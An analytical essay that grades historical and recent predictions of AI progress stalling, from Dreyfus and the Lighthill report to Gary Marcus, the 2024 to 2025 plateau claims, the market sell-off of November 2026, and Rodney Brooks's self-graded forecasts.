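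Armstrong and colleagues also find that Dreyfus overreached. He treated the limits of the methods of the time as limits on digital computers, and did not foresee that researchers would find new methods. Dreyfus later said he had never claimed AI's achievements were impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues give this no weight because his 1965 text strongly suggests that progress was bounded.

Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics but changed his mind when he read the report. He judged its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". He reads the wording more leniently than Armstrong and colleagues do. When Dreyfus calls something impossible for a digital computer, Muehlhauser takes him to mean one programmed with the methods of the day, and notes that other people at the time used the term just as loosely.

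Much of the later scoring depends on whether Dreyfus meant all digital computers or only programs built from explicit symbols and rules. The systems of the past fifteen years refute the broader claim but are mostly irrelevant to the narrower one, because they learn from data. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus later divided the field into two schools, one associated with logic and problem solving and the other with statistics and learning. The 1965 report was mainly an attack on the first. Even on the narrower reading, chess is a problem for his prediction, because the programs that overtook the best human players relied heavily on fast search, which he had expected to be of little help in chess.

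Muehlhauser's verdict is also short on detail. He writes that he had time only to report his impressions, and that he can't know how the report would have struck him if he hadn't known what happened over the next fifty years. His judgement isn't fully independent of the other favourable one, because the 2014 paper was among his sources.

Pamela McCorduck is much less kind to Dreyfus in her history of AI. Muehlhauser says her chapter on him left him with the impression that Dreyfus argued poorly, was badly misinformed about the state of the field, and deserved to be ignored. Seymour Papert of MIT had criticized Dreyfus similarly in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He accused Dreyfus of treating his own failure to imagine how an algorithm could work as evidence that none existed, and found "nothing but muddle" in his explanation of why machines could play checkers but not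 chess. Computers' later success at chess makes this last complaint look fairly sound.

The two camps are partly answering different questions, since a forecaster can have a poor argument and still be right about the next twenty years. Muehlhauser also thinks AI researchers hardly responded to Dreyfus and, when they did, often misrepresented claims that a reader could easily check. Daniel Crevier, another historian of the field, thought time had proved some of Dreyfus's comments accurate and perceptive, and that researchers might have acted on them much earlier if he had been less aggressive.

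### ALPAC, 1966

By 1964, the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had funded research on machine translation for about a decade. That April, according to Hutchins (1996), a joint group of the three agencies set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its chairman was John Pierce, the Bell Labs research director who had said in 1961 that he did not know what was going to happen.

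ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (National Academies, 1966) answered more firmly that there was no immediate prospect of machine translation for general scientific text, meaning useful text produced without any human translation or editing. This claim is close to Bar-Hillel's, but it covers a short, unspecified period instead of his "altogether". The report also argued that research in linguistics must use computers.

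The loss of government funding after the report was perhaps less sudden than is usually said. Pangeanic, a translation company, considers the report's impact exaggerated and notes that some American projects continued, including one at Wayne State University. The decline had probably also begun earlier, since Harvard had already stopped working on Russian. When Nelson (1967) described the report in *Science*, only a few American institutions still had projects, among them the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA. "The bloom is now off the rose," Nelson wrote, and suggested that the report might help end work on the subject.

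### *Perceptrons*, 1969

Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* was about a kind of machine that Frank Rosenblatt had built in the late 1950s. His had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. Training changed the weights until the outputs matched the examples. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine could recognise only a limited range of patterns if it had just one layer of weights between input and output.

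Minsky and Papert's theorem is still true, but it counts as a prediction of a stall only when combined with the claim that extra layers would not help. They suspected this, but they offered it as an intuition and gave no date.

Haigh found in Communications of the ACM that neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s. Extra layers removed the limits that Minsky and Papert had proved, but made it unclear how to adjust the weights when many paths connected an input to an output. The 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams presented a solution. Two of its three authors had trained in psychology, and much of the revival took place outside the leading AI laboratories. Nobody can say how much sooner the revival would have come if Minsky and Papert's book had not discouraged people, or whether the computers of the 1970s could have trained such networks.

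### Lighthill, 1973

The Lighthill report also began with a funder, the Science Research Council, which paid for most British university science. Its head, Brian Flowers, asked for the report. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* says it was meant to help the council decide on requests for money. Lighthill was a famous expert on fluid dynamics who claimed no previous acquaintance with AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he presents his survey as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers.

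Lighthill's report covers the whole field of AI. Its most damaging finding was that discoveries so far had nowhere had the impact that researchers had promised. The council printed it with replies in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), *Lighthill Report*, including one from Donald Michie, whose own field was at stake.

In the 1980s, Britain restored the AI funding it had withdrawn after the Lighthill report. It did so on the advice of the official Alvey report, when fear of Japan was pushing up government spending on AI, so the restored funding is weak evidence that Lighthill had been wrong about the science.

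### Reports that help to cause what they predict

The ALPAC and Lighthill reports mainly assessed the state of research rather than predicting future funding. In each case, the funder that commissioned the report cut funding because of its findings. The cuts are therefore not evidence that the reports foresaw the first AI winter, although many accounts credit them with doing so.

The fair test is whether the research was really stuck, but funding cuts complicate it. They leave fewer people working on the problem, which makes a pessimistic forecast about capability more likely to come true. Evidence from places the report did not affect can help separate technical trouble from the effects of the cuts. The computer scientist Danny Hillis recalled that MIT's AI laboratory was in "explosive growth" when he arrived in 1974. When he returned a few years later, he found that the problems looked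 more difficult and that methods which worked in simple demonstrations did not extend to complicated cases. MIT did not depend on Lighthill's council, so Hillis's account suggests that at least some of the technical trouble was real, although it is only one person's recollection.

IBM began its speech research in the 1970s with commercial aims and eventually made progress on translation by giving up hand-written rules. This supports ALPAC's low opinion of the methods of its time, but it also suggests that a government that funded other methods might have got results sooner.

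Other people who predicted a stall also had sponsors. Bar-Hillel wrote *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959) for the US Office of Naval Research, which also supported his 1960 survey, and RAND was paying Dreyfus. The difference is only in how directly the report's reader controlled the budget.

### Warnings in the 1980s

John Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980, which appears in some lists of AI skepticism, was not a prediction that progress would stop. Searle argued that a program could behave exactly like a Chinese speaker and still understand no Chinese. From the intuitions behind the argument, Armstrong and colleagues infer a forecast that researchers who ascribed understanding to simple symbol-manipulating programs would not succeed with that approach. They judge the forecast correct, but it is weak evidence of foresight because they inferred it more than thirty years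 later, when the outcome was known.

The warnings about expert systems came from inside the field. In 1982, near the start of the boom, Patrick Winston, then head of MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* he was worried that a fad would create "romantic expectations" and lead to great disappointment when AI failed to meet them, "as happened before".

At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott opened a panel by describing a deep unease among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. They worried that expectations were too high and would eventually lead to disaster. He said researchers should discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent an "AI Winter."

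McDermott warned that a winter might come if expectations went unchecked, and he hoped to prevent it. Such a conditional warning is hard to score fairly. If no winter had followed, he could have been mistaken, or researchers could have taken his advice. Counting every unfulfilled warning as a false alarm would therefore count the ones that worked as errors. Crediting ALPAC with predicting the funding cuts has a similar problem, because the committee influenced those cuts.

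Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, an AI researcher known for his work on language, also spoke to *Fortune* in 1984. They argued that expert systems relied largely on twenty-year-old programming techniques that had become practical only because computers were cheaper, and that real advances would have to wait for new breakthroughs. This comes close to predicting a capability stall for one approach. According to Wikipedia's account of the AI winters, they said that disappointment would certainly follow. That is a stronger claim than any in the *Fortune* passages Muehlhauser quotes, so a careful tally would need their original words.

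The boom lasted several more years after 1984. When it ended, product sales slumped and investors stopped funding new companies. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the technology partly survived under other names. During the 1990s, companies kept automating decisions with coded rules but called it business logic. Grants for AI became harder to get, but Haigh has seen no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses.

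### The 1990s and early 2000s

The record for these years is thin. The clearest statement comes from Rodney Brooks, a robot builder who became head of MIT's AI laboratory in 1997. "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more," he wrote in 1991, and he thought the field had retreated into specialised subproblems. He believed that traditional AI, in which a program plans its actions from an internal model of the world, had stalled, and he wanted robots that reacted directly to their surroundings. His claim about traditional AI set no time limit and did not extend to other approaches. By the early 2000s the company that Brooks founded with his students had sold millions of robotic vacuum cleaners. In language processing, statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules by about 1992.

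David Brée, who led the AI group at Manchester University, told a student interviewer in 1994 that AI was mostly just "thrashing around", with perhaps three islands of success, the most recent being neural networks. He was describing the current state of the field and made no forecast.

The record is thin, perhaps partly because AI was already in a winter and partly because so much successful work went by other names that skeptics had less to argue against. Neural networks drew a flurry of attention in the mid-1990s, then remained marginal until the 2010s. If anyone predicted this second lull, the prediction is not well known.

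### Why the surviving calls tend to be correct ones

The dozen or so stall predictions found from these forty years are very few, and there must have been more. In 1976 McDermott wrote that "many critics" thought AI had crossed the border into crackpottery. If these critics predicted stalls, most of their predictions are missing from the standard histories.

The stall predictions still on record are more likely to be ones that came true, because histories of the AI winters quote the people who warned of them, while historians explaining a success have little reason to look for people who doubted it. McDermott's remark at a conference panel is famous because a downturn followed and people called it an "AI winter", the term he had used.

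Failed skeptical predictions are recorded mainly when an opponent mentions them. Herbert Gelernter, who built a program that proved geometry theorems, wrote in 1960 that three years earlier "the dominant opinion was that the geometry machine would not exist today". Many experts had apparently made a pessimistic forecast that failed within three years. Gelernter named none of them in that passage, and it appears in Dreyfus's report only because Gelernter went on to predict, wrongly, that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963. Bar-Hillel likewise mentions in passing, without naming them, people who had been highly skeptical of machine translation until early results convinced them that it was not just a wild idea.

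Failed optimistic predictions were easier to find. Dreyfus collected them, and remarked that Bar-Hillel liked to do so as well. One in Dreyfus's collection came from Bar-Hillel's own survey, which repeated an estimate that a reliable, versatile print reader was about five years away. More than five years later, no such reader existed.

An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose critics made 50 stall predictions and 10 came true, a hit rate of 20%. If historians recorded eight of the correct predictions and four of the 40 wrong ones, a later reader would find 12 predictions and calculate a hit rate of 67%. The true proportions are unknown, and the bias may be smaller, since enthusiasts also like to recall famous skeptics who were wrong. To measure it, someone would have to read the trade press, grant reviews and conference discussions of the time in full, and record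 every prediction before checking how it turned out.

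## Stall predictions from 2012 to 2026

Most of the stall predictions from these years that people still discuss are online in their original wording, so they are much easier to check than those of the 1960s. The earlier sample is biased toward correct predictions, because histories of the AI winters preserved the warnings that came true. The sample since 2012 is also biased, but perhaps toward wrong predictions, because AI has mostly advanced and its supporters have liked to quote people who said it wouldn't.

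### Early doubts about deep learning

Deep learning drew wide attention in 2012, when a neural network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a large margin. That November, Gary Marcus argued in *Is "Deep Learning" a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), published in *The New Yorker*, that the technique was only part of what an intelligent machine would need, because it had no way to represent cause and effect and would struggle with abstract ideas. He criticized the technique without predicting that progress would stall.

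In December 2017, François Chollet wrote on Twitter that in vision and speech, where deep learning had made the most difference, the field had entered "diminishing returns territory" in 2016 and 2017. This was fair for image recognition. The ImageNet contest held its last round in 2017, when the best entries made few errors, and any test shows diminishing returns as scores approach the maximum. Researchers moved on to harder tasks, such as generating images, and we can't predict progress on those from a claim about the old tasks.

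Marcus quoted Chollet's remark at the start of *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), which describes ten limits of deep learning. He wrote that the technique might well be approaching a wall and that overselling it risked another AI winter, but he gave no date for either.

### The winter that people expected in 2018 and 2019

Much of the evidence for the next round of stall predictions came from self-driving cars. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Two months later, Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, published *AI winter is well on its way* (2018), the best-known stall prediction of the decade.

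Piekniewski argued that enthusiasm for deep learning was already weakening, most visibly in autonomous driving, where engineers had to deal with the real world. He also argued that the technique did not scale. According to OpenAI's figures, the computing power behind leading systems had grown enormously since 2012, but he saw no comparable growth in what the systems could do. He compared predicting an AI winter to predicting a stock market crash, which is almost certain to come but impossible to time. He thought the winter might come "sooner rather than later" but gave no date.

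Journalists raised similar doubts in milder terms. Russell Brandom's *Self-driving cars are headed toward an AI roadblock* (2018), in The Verge, reported skeptics' doubts that full autonomy was as close as the industry claimed. In January 2020 a BBC headline asked whether AI was on the cusp of a winter, and the article quoted Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying that some companies had overhyped AI. That June *The Economist* published a set of articles on AI's limits. Sebastian Schuchmann's *Probability of an Approaching AI Winter* (2019) compared the boom with the periods before the two earlier winters. None of these is easy to score, because asking whether a winter is coming or estimating its probability is not the same as predicting one.

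Later advances in AI capabilities went against Piekniewski's prediction. In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model that could write passable prose and attempt many tasks from a few examples. At the end of that year DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could. Both systems relied on deep learning, and GPT-3 was largely a much bigger version of an earlier model, an approach Piekniewski had said would not work.

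His prediction holds up slightly better if judged by funding. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2023* put private investment in AI in 2022 at $91.9 billion, about 27% less than in 2021 and the first annual fall in a decade. Someone who allowed five years for the prediction to come true and counted any drop in funding could call it correct. But technology investment fell generally that year as interest rates rose, and the release of ChatGPT brought investors back within months.

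His most accurate predictions were about self-driving cars. Uber gave up its self-driving unit in December 2020, and Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had backed, closed in 2022. But Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, and was still choosing processors for its robotaxis in December 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

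### Predictions that money or data would run out

Jérôme Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, expected rising costs to cause a stall. He told *Wired* in December 2019 that larger models worked better, but that the cost of the leading experiments was rising tenfold each year. An experiment could cost seven figures at the time, and he said nobody could afford nine or ten, so "at some point we're going to hit the wall". He added that in many ways the field had already hit it.

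Pesenti's prediction was one of the few to include a number, and the number was wrong. In April 2023, an interviewer asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether training the language model GPT-4 had cost $100 million, and he said it had cost more. Training costs had therefore reached nine figures within about three years of Pesenti's remark. Pesenti was right that costs could not rise tenfold every year, but slower growth was enough to reach that level. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier and colleagues, 2024) estimated that costs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. Pesenti's reasoning was sound if the tenfold rate was correct and companies' willingness to pay stayed at its 2019 level.

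Neil Thompson and three colleagues made a similar argument with more data in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021). They collected results from more than 1,000 papers and examined how much computation each improvement in accuracy had required. For image recognition, computation had grown with roughly the ninth power of the improvement, so halving the error rate took about 512 (2⁹) times as much. They projected that if the recent trend continued, the error rate on ImageNet would reach 5% in 2025, and training a system that accurate would cost $100 billion. They expected progress to slow unless researchers found more efficient methods.

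Villalobos and colleagues also made a conditional forecast in *Will we run out of data?* (2022). They estimated that developers of language models would probably exhaust the stock of high-quality writing before 2026, and that growth in the models might then slow unless new sources of data became available. In 2024 they revised the estimate to between 2026 and 2032. The first date has passed without a visible slowdown, but companies did turn to a new source, text that models generate themselves. As with Drew McDermott's warning in 1984, it is hard to say whether the forecast failed or people acted on it.

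### What Marcus claimed in 2022

Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022, is the most disputed stall prediction of the period, partly because it contains several claims.

Marcus began with Geoffrey Hinton's optimistic 2016 forecast that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them. Marcus replied that it had not replaced a single radiologist. He then argued that deep learning works well when rough answers are good enough, and badly when errors are costly or a situation is unusual. As evidence he described language models that gave dangerous advice or stated falsehoods fluently. Most of this was accurate about the systems of early 2022.

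In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's errors in predicting the next word fall along a smooth curve as the model, its training data and the computing power grow. Many people in the industry took these curves, known as scaling laws, as grounds to keep building larger models. Marcus objected that the curves measured the wrong thing, because predicting words is not the same as comprehension, and that they were only observations, which might not hold forever. He cited work from DeepMind and Google in which larger models had improved little on truthfulness, toxicity or common sense, and concluded that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns".

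His remedy was to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit rules and variables. One of his examples was a 2021 contest in the computer game NetHack, where a hand-written symbolic program easily beat the best deep-learning entry.

The title "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" suggests that this is happening now, but Marcus wrote only "perhaps" in the key passage. He gave no date in either place and did not say which measurement would prove him wrong.

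Within a month OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which drew convincing pictures from written descriptions, and Google announced a language model much larger than GPT-3 that performed better on many reasoning tasks. In *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander found that newer language models no longer made many of the mistakes Marcus had collected from older ones. He expected larger models to fix most of the rest. Marcus replied that new mistakes of the same kind would keep appearing. That is probably true, but models can become much more capable without becoming reliable.

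### Plateau calls from 2023 to 2025

William Eden predicted an AI winter, arguing that AI systems were too unreliable, that hardware limits would keep them from getting much better, and that they might not make enough money. In March 2023, shortly after GPT-4 came out, Erich Grunewald responded with *The Prospect of an AI Winter* (2023), which put the chance of a winter by 2030 at 5%.

Grunewald thought an AI winter was unlikely and put the probability at 5%. He counted a winter only if annual global investment in AI fell by at least 50%, because he thought a loss of excitement alone was not enough. The 27% fall in private investment in 2022 falls short of that threshold. This definition makes his forecast one of the few that anyone can grade without arguing about wording, although a single event can't show whether 5% was the right probability.

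Two people with close ties to OpenAI also suggested that one approach was nearing its end, though neither expected AI as a whole to stall. In April 2023 Altman said that the era of ever larger models was ending and that developers would improve them in other ways. In October Bill Gates, whose former company Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer, told the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* that there were many reasons to think GPT technology had reached a plateau. He acknowledged that people at OpenAI disagreed and that he might be wrong.

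The press reported evidence of such a plateau a year later. That November, The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* (2024) reported that, according to OpenAI employees, the company's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and was not reliably better at some tasks, including coding. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. In *OpenAI and others seek new path to smarter AI as current methods hit limitations* (2024), Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of scaling, told Krystal Hu and Anna Tong that gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of it.

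Altman answered on social media that "there is no wall", but the reports about Orion were largely right. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, to a lukewarm reception, and Altman said it would be the company's last model that did not reason step by step before answering.

But the reports described only one stage of training, though many readers took them to be about AI as a whole. OpenAI already had another method that used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and training strengthens the ones that work. The method also let the model use more computation on each answer. In December 2024, about six weeks after the reports, OpenAI announced o3, which it had trained this way. The model scored 76% on a reasoning test that Chollet had designed, where the company's best conventional model had scored about 5%.

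The next wave of stall predictions followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Altman had raised expectations by comparing it to an expert with a doctorate, but many users found it only somewhat better than the models they already had. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Cal Newport, a computer scientist, argued in *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (*The New Yorker*, 2025) that companies had gone from building larger models to refining existing ones.

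But GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5. We can't tell from a disappointing result from a smaller training run what a larger run would have achieved.

That August, Altman said that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. People often cite his remark alongside predictions of a plateau, but he was talking about prices, and he kept planning to spend enormous sums on data centres.

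### What the Epoch index measures

To judge predictions of a plateau, we need a measure that covers the whole period. Single tests don't stay useful long enough, because models' scores go from near zero to near the maximum in a few years. Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of tests using a method that examiners use to compare pupils who took different exams.

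The method gives each model a capability and each test a difficulty and a slope. It assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. One far above it should score nearly 100%, and the slope sets how quickly the score rises in between. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the known results at once. It can then compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models' results link the tests they did take. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If the formula's assumptions are right, a gain of ten points represents the same step anywhere on the scale, but a score of 150 doesn't mean "15% more capable" than 130.

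| Model | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The November 2024 reports of a plateau came almost exactly in the middle of this period. The best score rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, and by 24.7 points in the 21 months from o1 to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, and estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before that month and roughly 15 after it, an increase of about 90%. By this measure, predictions made in late 2024 or in August 2025 that AI progress would slow markedly within a year were wrong. Gates was speaking during the slower stretch, which ended about six months later.

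The index has limits that favour the skeptics a little. Companies may train their models to do well on the tests people watch. Most tests measure whether an answer is right, and very few measure how badly a model fails in ordinary use, which was much of Marcus's complaint. The index also starts too late to be used to check the predictions made in 2018 and 2019. But any stall large enough to be called one should appear in the index, and none does.

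### Whether there was a wall

Marcus thinks events have proved him right. In *CONFIRMED: LLMs have indeed reached a point of diminishing returns* (2024), he responded to the news about Orion by noting that his 2022 essay was about pure scaling, meaning adding data and computing power without fundamentally changing the design. Labs had found that pure scaling brought smaller gains than before, and had turned to other methods. He went further in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), arguing that the newest models succeeded partly because they ran ordinary computer code while working on a problem, and that code is a symbolic tool of the kind he had recommended.

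This argument has considerable merit. Sutskever and OpenAI conceded much of the point about pre-training, and Epoch notes that the 2024 acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. If labs had only made GPT-4 larger, progress might well have slowed.

The first argument against him is about timing. GPT-4 came out a year after his essay. It cost far more to train than GPT-3 and was much better, so scaling had at least one large success left when he wrote. If there was a wall, it came more than two and a half years after he said deep learning was hitting one, and it may not have lasted. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited better pre-training for much of the improvement and said he saw no walls. Vinyals had an obvious interest in saying so, whereas Sutskever's remarks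 had carried weight partly because they went against his own record. The two men were also describing different models.

Marcus's critics can also point out that the newer methods are deep learning. A reasoning model is a neural network, and reinforcement learning changes its weights much as earlier training did. Access to a code interpreter makes the system a hybrid in a loose sense, but its designers did not build in the explicit rules and variables that Marcus had in mind in 2022, and the network controls when the tool runs.

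The essay was therefore wrong as a prediction about deep learning, the subject of its title. Read as a prediction that larger pre-training runs would bring smaller gains, it was arguably right, if the horizon is three years or more. It would be wrong to credit Marcus with the second prediction without noting that most readers in 2022 understood him to mean the first.

### The sell-off of November 2026

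Falling prices of AI shares gave the skeptics their best evidence in years. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, reached a record on October 6, 2026, and then fell. At the end of that month, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft lost $900 billion in market value in one day after publishing quarterly results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Early in November, voters in the American midterm elections backed limits on data centres, and *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 had fallen 4.4% and that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its peak.

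Stocks fell steeply again on Friday, November 20. *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, an Associated Press (AP) report (Troise and Veiga, 2026), reported that the S&P 500 lost 3.7% that day and the Nasdaq 5.3%. An index of chip makers lost 10.7%, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 13.8%. Anthropic's shares fell 9.1%, a day after the company first sold stock to the public in the largest such sale ever. By then the seven technology companies that had led the market had lost more than $4 trillion in about six weeks, according to an analysis by the news agency AFP in The Standard (2026).

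Prices then recovered much of the loss. In the following week, the S&P 500 made its biggest gain since April 2025, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/27/2026* (2026). The table combines the AP's closing figures with those in La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 12/2/2026* (2026).

| Index | Close on November 20 | Change since January 1 | Close on December 2 | Change since January 1 |
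|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 6,910.39 | +0.9% | 7,401.26 | +8.1% |
| Nasdaq | 22,617.73 | −2.7% | 24,689.01 | +6.2% |

The S&P 500 was up 14.2% for the year at its October peak, according to ANI's *Wall Street Struggles in November Amidst Cooling Artificial Intelligence*. It had therefore fallen nearly 12% by its close on November 20, and it regained a little over half of that by December 2. The Nasdaq, by comparison, lost more than three quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, when the dot-com bubble burst.

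None of the reports gives a slowdown in AI itself as a cause. Investors worried that companies were spending too much and had not shown how they would earn the money back. AP (2026) added that high interest rates, partly a result of the war with Iran, had made it harder to borrow for data centres, and that Democratic victories in the midterms had raised the prospect of regulation. Nvidia had a further problem when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. Its shares rose 31.5% on the day he came back, then fell again. Because the share price reacts so strongly to who runs the company, it is not a good measure of what AI can do.

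Doubts about AI's usefulness come closest to a claim about its capabilities. Goldman Sachs analysts, cited by ANI, found that executives at about two thirds of large American companies had discussed AI on their latest earnings calls, but that most gave no specific evidence that it had made them more productive. AI could still be improving rapidly, since a company may need years to reorganise its work around a new tool. But the lack of clear gains is a serious problem for anyone who has lent money expecting them to come quickly.

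Lenders were more alarmed than the share indexes suggest. By November 25 the yield on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had risen to almost 18%, a level at which investors see a substantial risk of default. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that the cost of insuring the debts of Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave had also reached record highs. Dell's shares fell 7.2% that day even though it had just raised its forecasts for the third time that year. If the sell-off does reduce funding, it will most likely do so by making debt more expensive. Business Standard notes that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter. Alphabet and Meta were planning to raise $85 billion and $95 billion, respectively, by issuing shares.

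So far spending has not fallen. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the same four companies spent more than $210 billion on capital projects between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier. They planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in the whole of 2026, slightly below the July figure. Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes the cut to other firms delivering capacity late, and Meta had raised the lower end of its range. For these companies alone to meet Grunewald's definition of a winter, their annual spending would have to fall below about $365 billion.

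Those plans predate the November fall, so they can't show how the companies reacted to it. They are also an imperfect measure of research budgets, because data centres serve paying customers as well as researchers. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) described analysts trimming their forecasts for AI construction on November 12, while companies that rent out chips still had customers lined up for years ahead. Results for the last quarter of 2026, due early in 2027, will be the first test of whether the fall affected spending.

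New models were still coming out. Xinhua reported that on December 1 Nvidia released several, including Nemotron 4, and Amazon unveiled one called Ergo. Two announcements on one day don't show that the rate of releases has held up, but they make it unlikely that the field has stopped.

Among the stall predictions, these events matter most for Chollet's suggestion that the AI bubble would burst in 2026. Adam Sarhan, who runs a financial platform, told AFP in November that the bubble had "already deflated". Chollet was right if a 10% correction counts as a burst bubble, but not yet if the term requires a lasting collapse like the one in 2000. Both indexes were higher on December 2 than at the start of the year.

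## Skeptics' records graded claim by claim

People tend to remember a skeptic for one striking prediction, which may be the best or worst they ever made. Grading all of a skeptic's predictions avoids this problem. Rodney Brooks has graded his own every year since 2019. Gary Marcus graded a set of his own predictions, which a critic then regraded. Dave Goldblatt had two language models grade more than 2,000 of Marcus's claims. Predictions that AI progress would stall make up only a small part of each record.

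### Brooks's dates and colours

On January 1, 2018, Brooks, the robot builder who once headed MIT's AI laboratory, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. He promised to review them every January 1 until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) explains his three kinds of date. "NET 2021" means that something will happen no earlier than 2021, "BY 2021" that it will happen by then, and "NIML" ("not in my lifetime") that it won't happen before 2050. Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date. He colours each date once the outcome is clear.

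| Colour | Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Accurate | The event came by its BY date, or had not come before its NET date |
| Red | Too pessimistic | The event came before its NET date, or came at all when he had written NIML |
| Blue | Too optimistic | The BY date passed without the event |

NET predictions are easy to get right under these rules because they count as correct when the year arrives, even if the event never happens. Brooks predicted that no American freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021. None did, so he called himself "technically correct", but he admitted that he had expected such lanes and that nobody seemed to be working on them. A forecaster could get every NET prediction right by choosing very late years.

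But Brooks's years were not safe choices by the standards of the time. In his talks he used a list of 21 predictions that others had made about driverless cars by March 2017. By January 2021, 12 had missed their dates and none of the rest had come true.

His "no earlier than" (NET) predictions are not predictions of stagnation. He expected a robot that could help old people wash and get out of bed no earlier than 2028, and he would be right if one arrived in 2035 after years of steady progress.

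### When the press would give up on deep learning

Brooks's AI table has 14 rows, and only three of them have a BY date alone. All three predict growing doubt about deep learning, among academics by 2017, in the technical press by 2018 and in the popular press by 2020. For the third, he wrote that the popular press would start running stories that the era of deep learning was over. This is the closest the table comes to predicting stagnation. It concerns what reporters write, so it should be graded on public mood, and it could have come true while deep learning kept improving.

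In January 2020, Brooks thought the press had not quite reached that point. A year later he wrote that hype was still the main theme, but that some outlets, such as *The Economist*, had accepted that deep learning was oversold. "So we are there," he concluded. He cited a headline that an understanding of AI's limitations was starting to sink in. This is weaker than his prediction, because a technology can be oversold and still have most of its era ahead of it. On a strict reading, the stories he predicted had not appeared by his deadline.

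Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), a machine-compiled list of 29 people's failed predictions, grades Brooks's prediction about the press as too pessimistic because GPT-3 came out in 2020 and the boom accelerated. Keenable's only source is the website Forecast Fools, and there seems to be no published assessment behind the verdict. The reason is also poor, since GPT-3 is evidence about what AI could do and Brooks was predicting press coverage. Under his own rules, a missed BY date counts as too *optimistic*. Both labels make some sense, because he was too pessimistic about deep learning and too optimistic about how soon reporters would agree with him.

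Brooks is the only one of Keenable's 12 forecasters from the past decade who erred on the pessimistic side. This doesn't show that skeptics are rarely wrong, because the list includes only one failure per person and leaves out all successes and any predictions without a deadline.

By January 2021 Brooks admitted to only one prediction that was too pessimistic, and in it he had underestimated how quickly investors would become skeptical, rather than AI itself. He had said that venture capitalists would not realise before 2021 that a start-up needed more than deep learning to succeed, but he now thought many of them had realised it earlier.

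In the same post he compared GPT-3 to a ouija board and wrote that its rants would keep it out of any serious product. Less than two years later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, built on a successor to GPT-3. His remark about GPT-3 was not in the 2018 tables, so the colours don't apply to it.

### Whether something replaced deep learning

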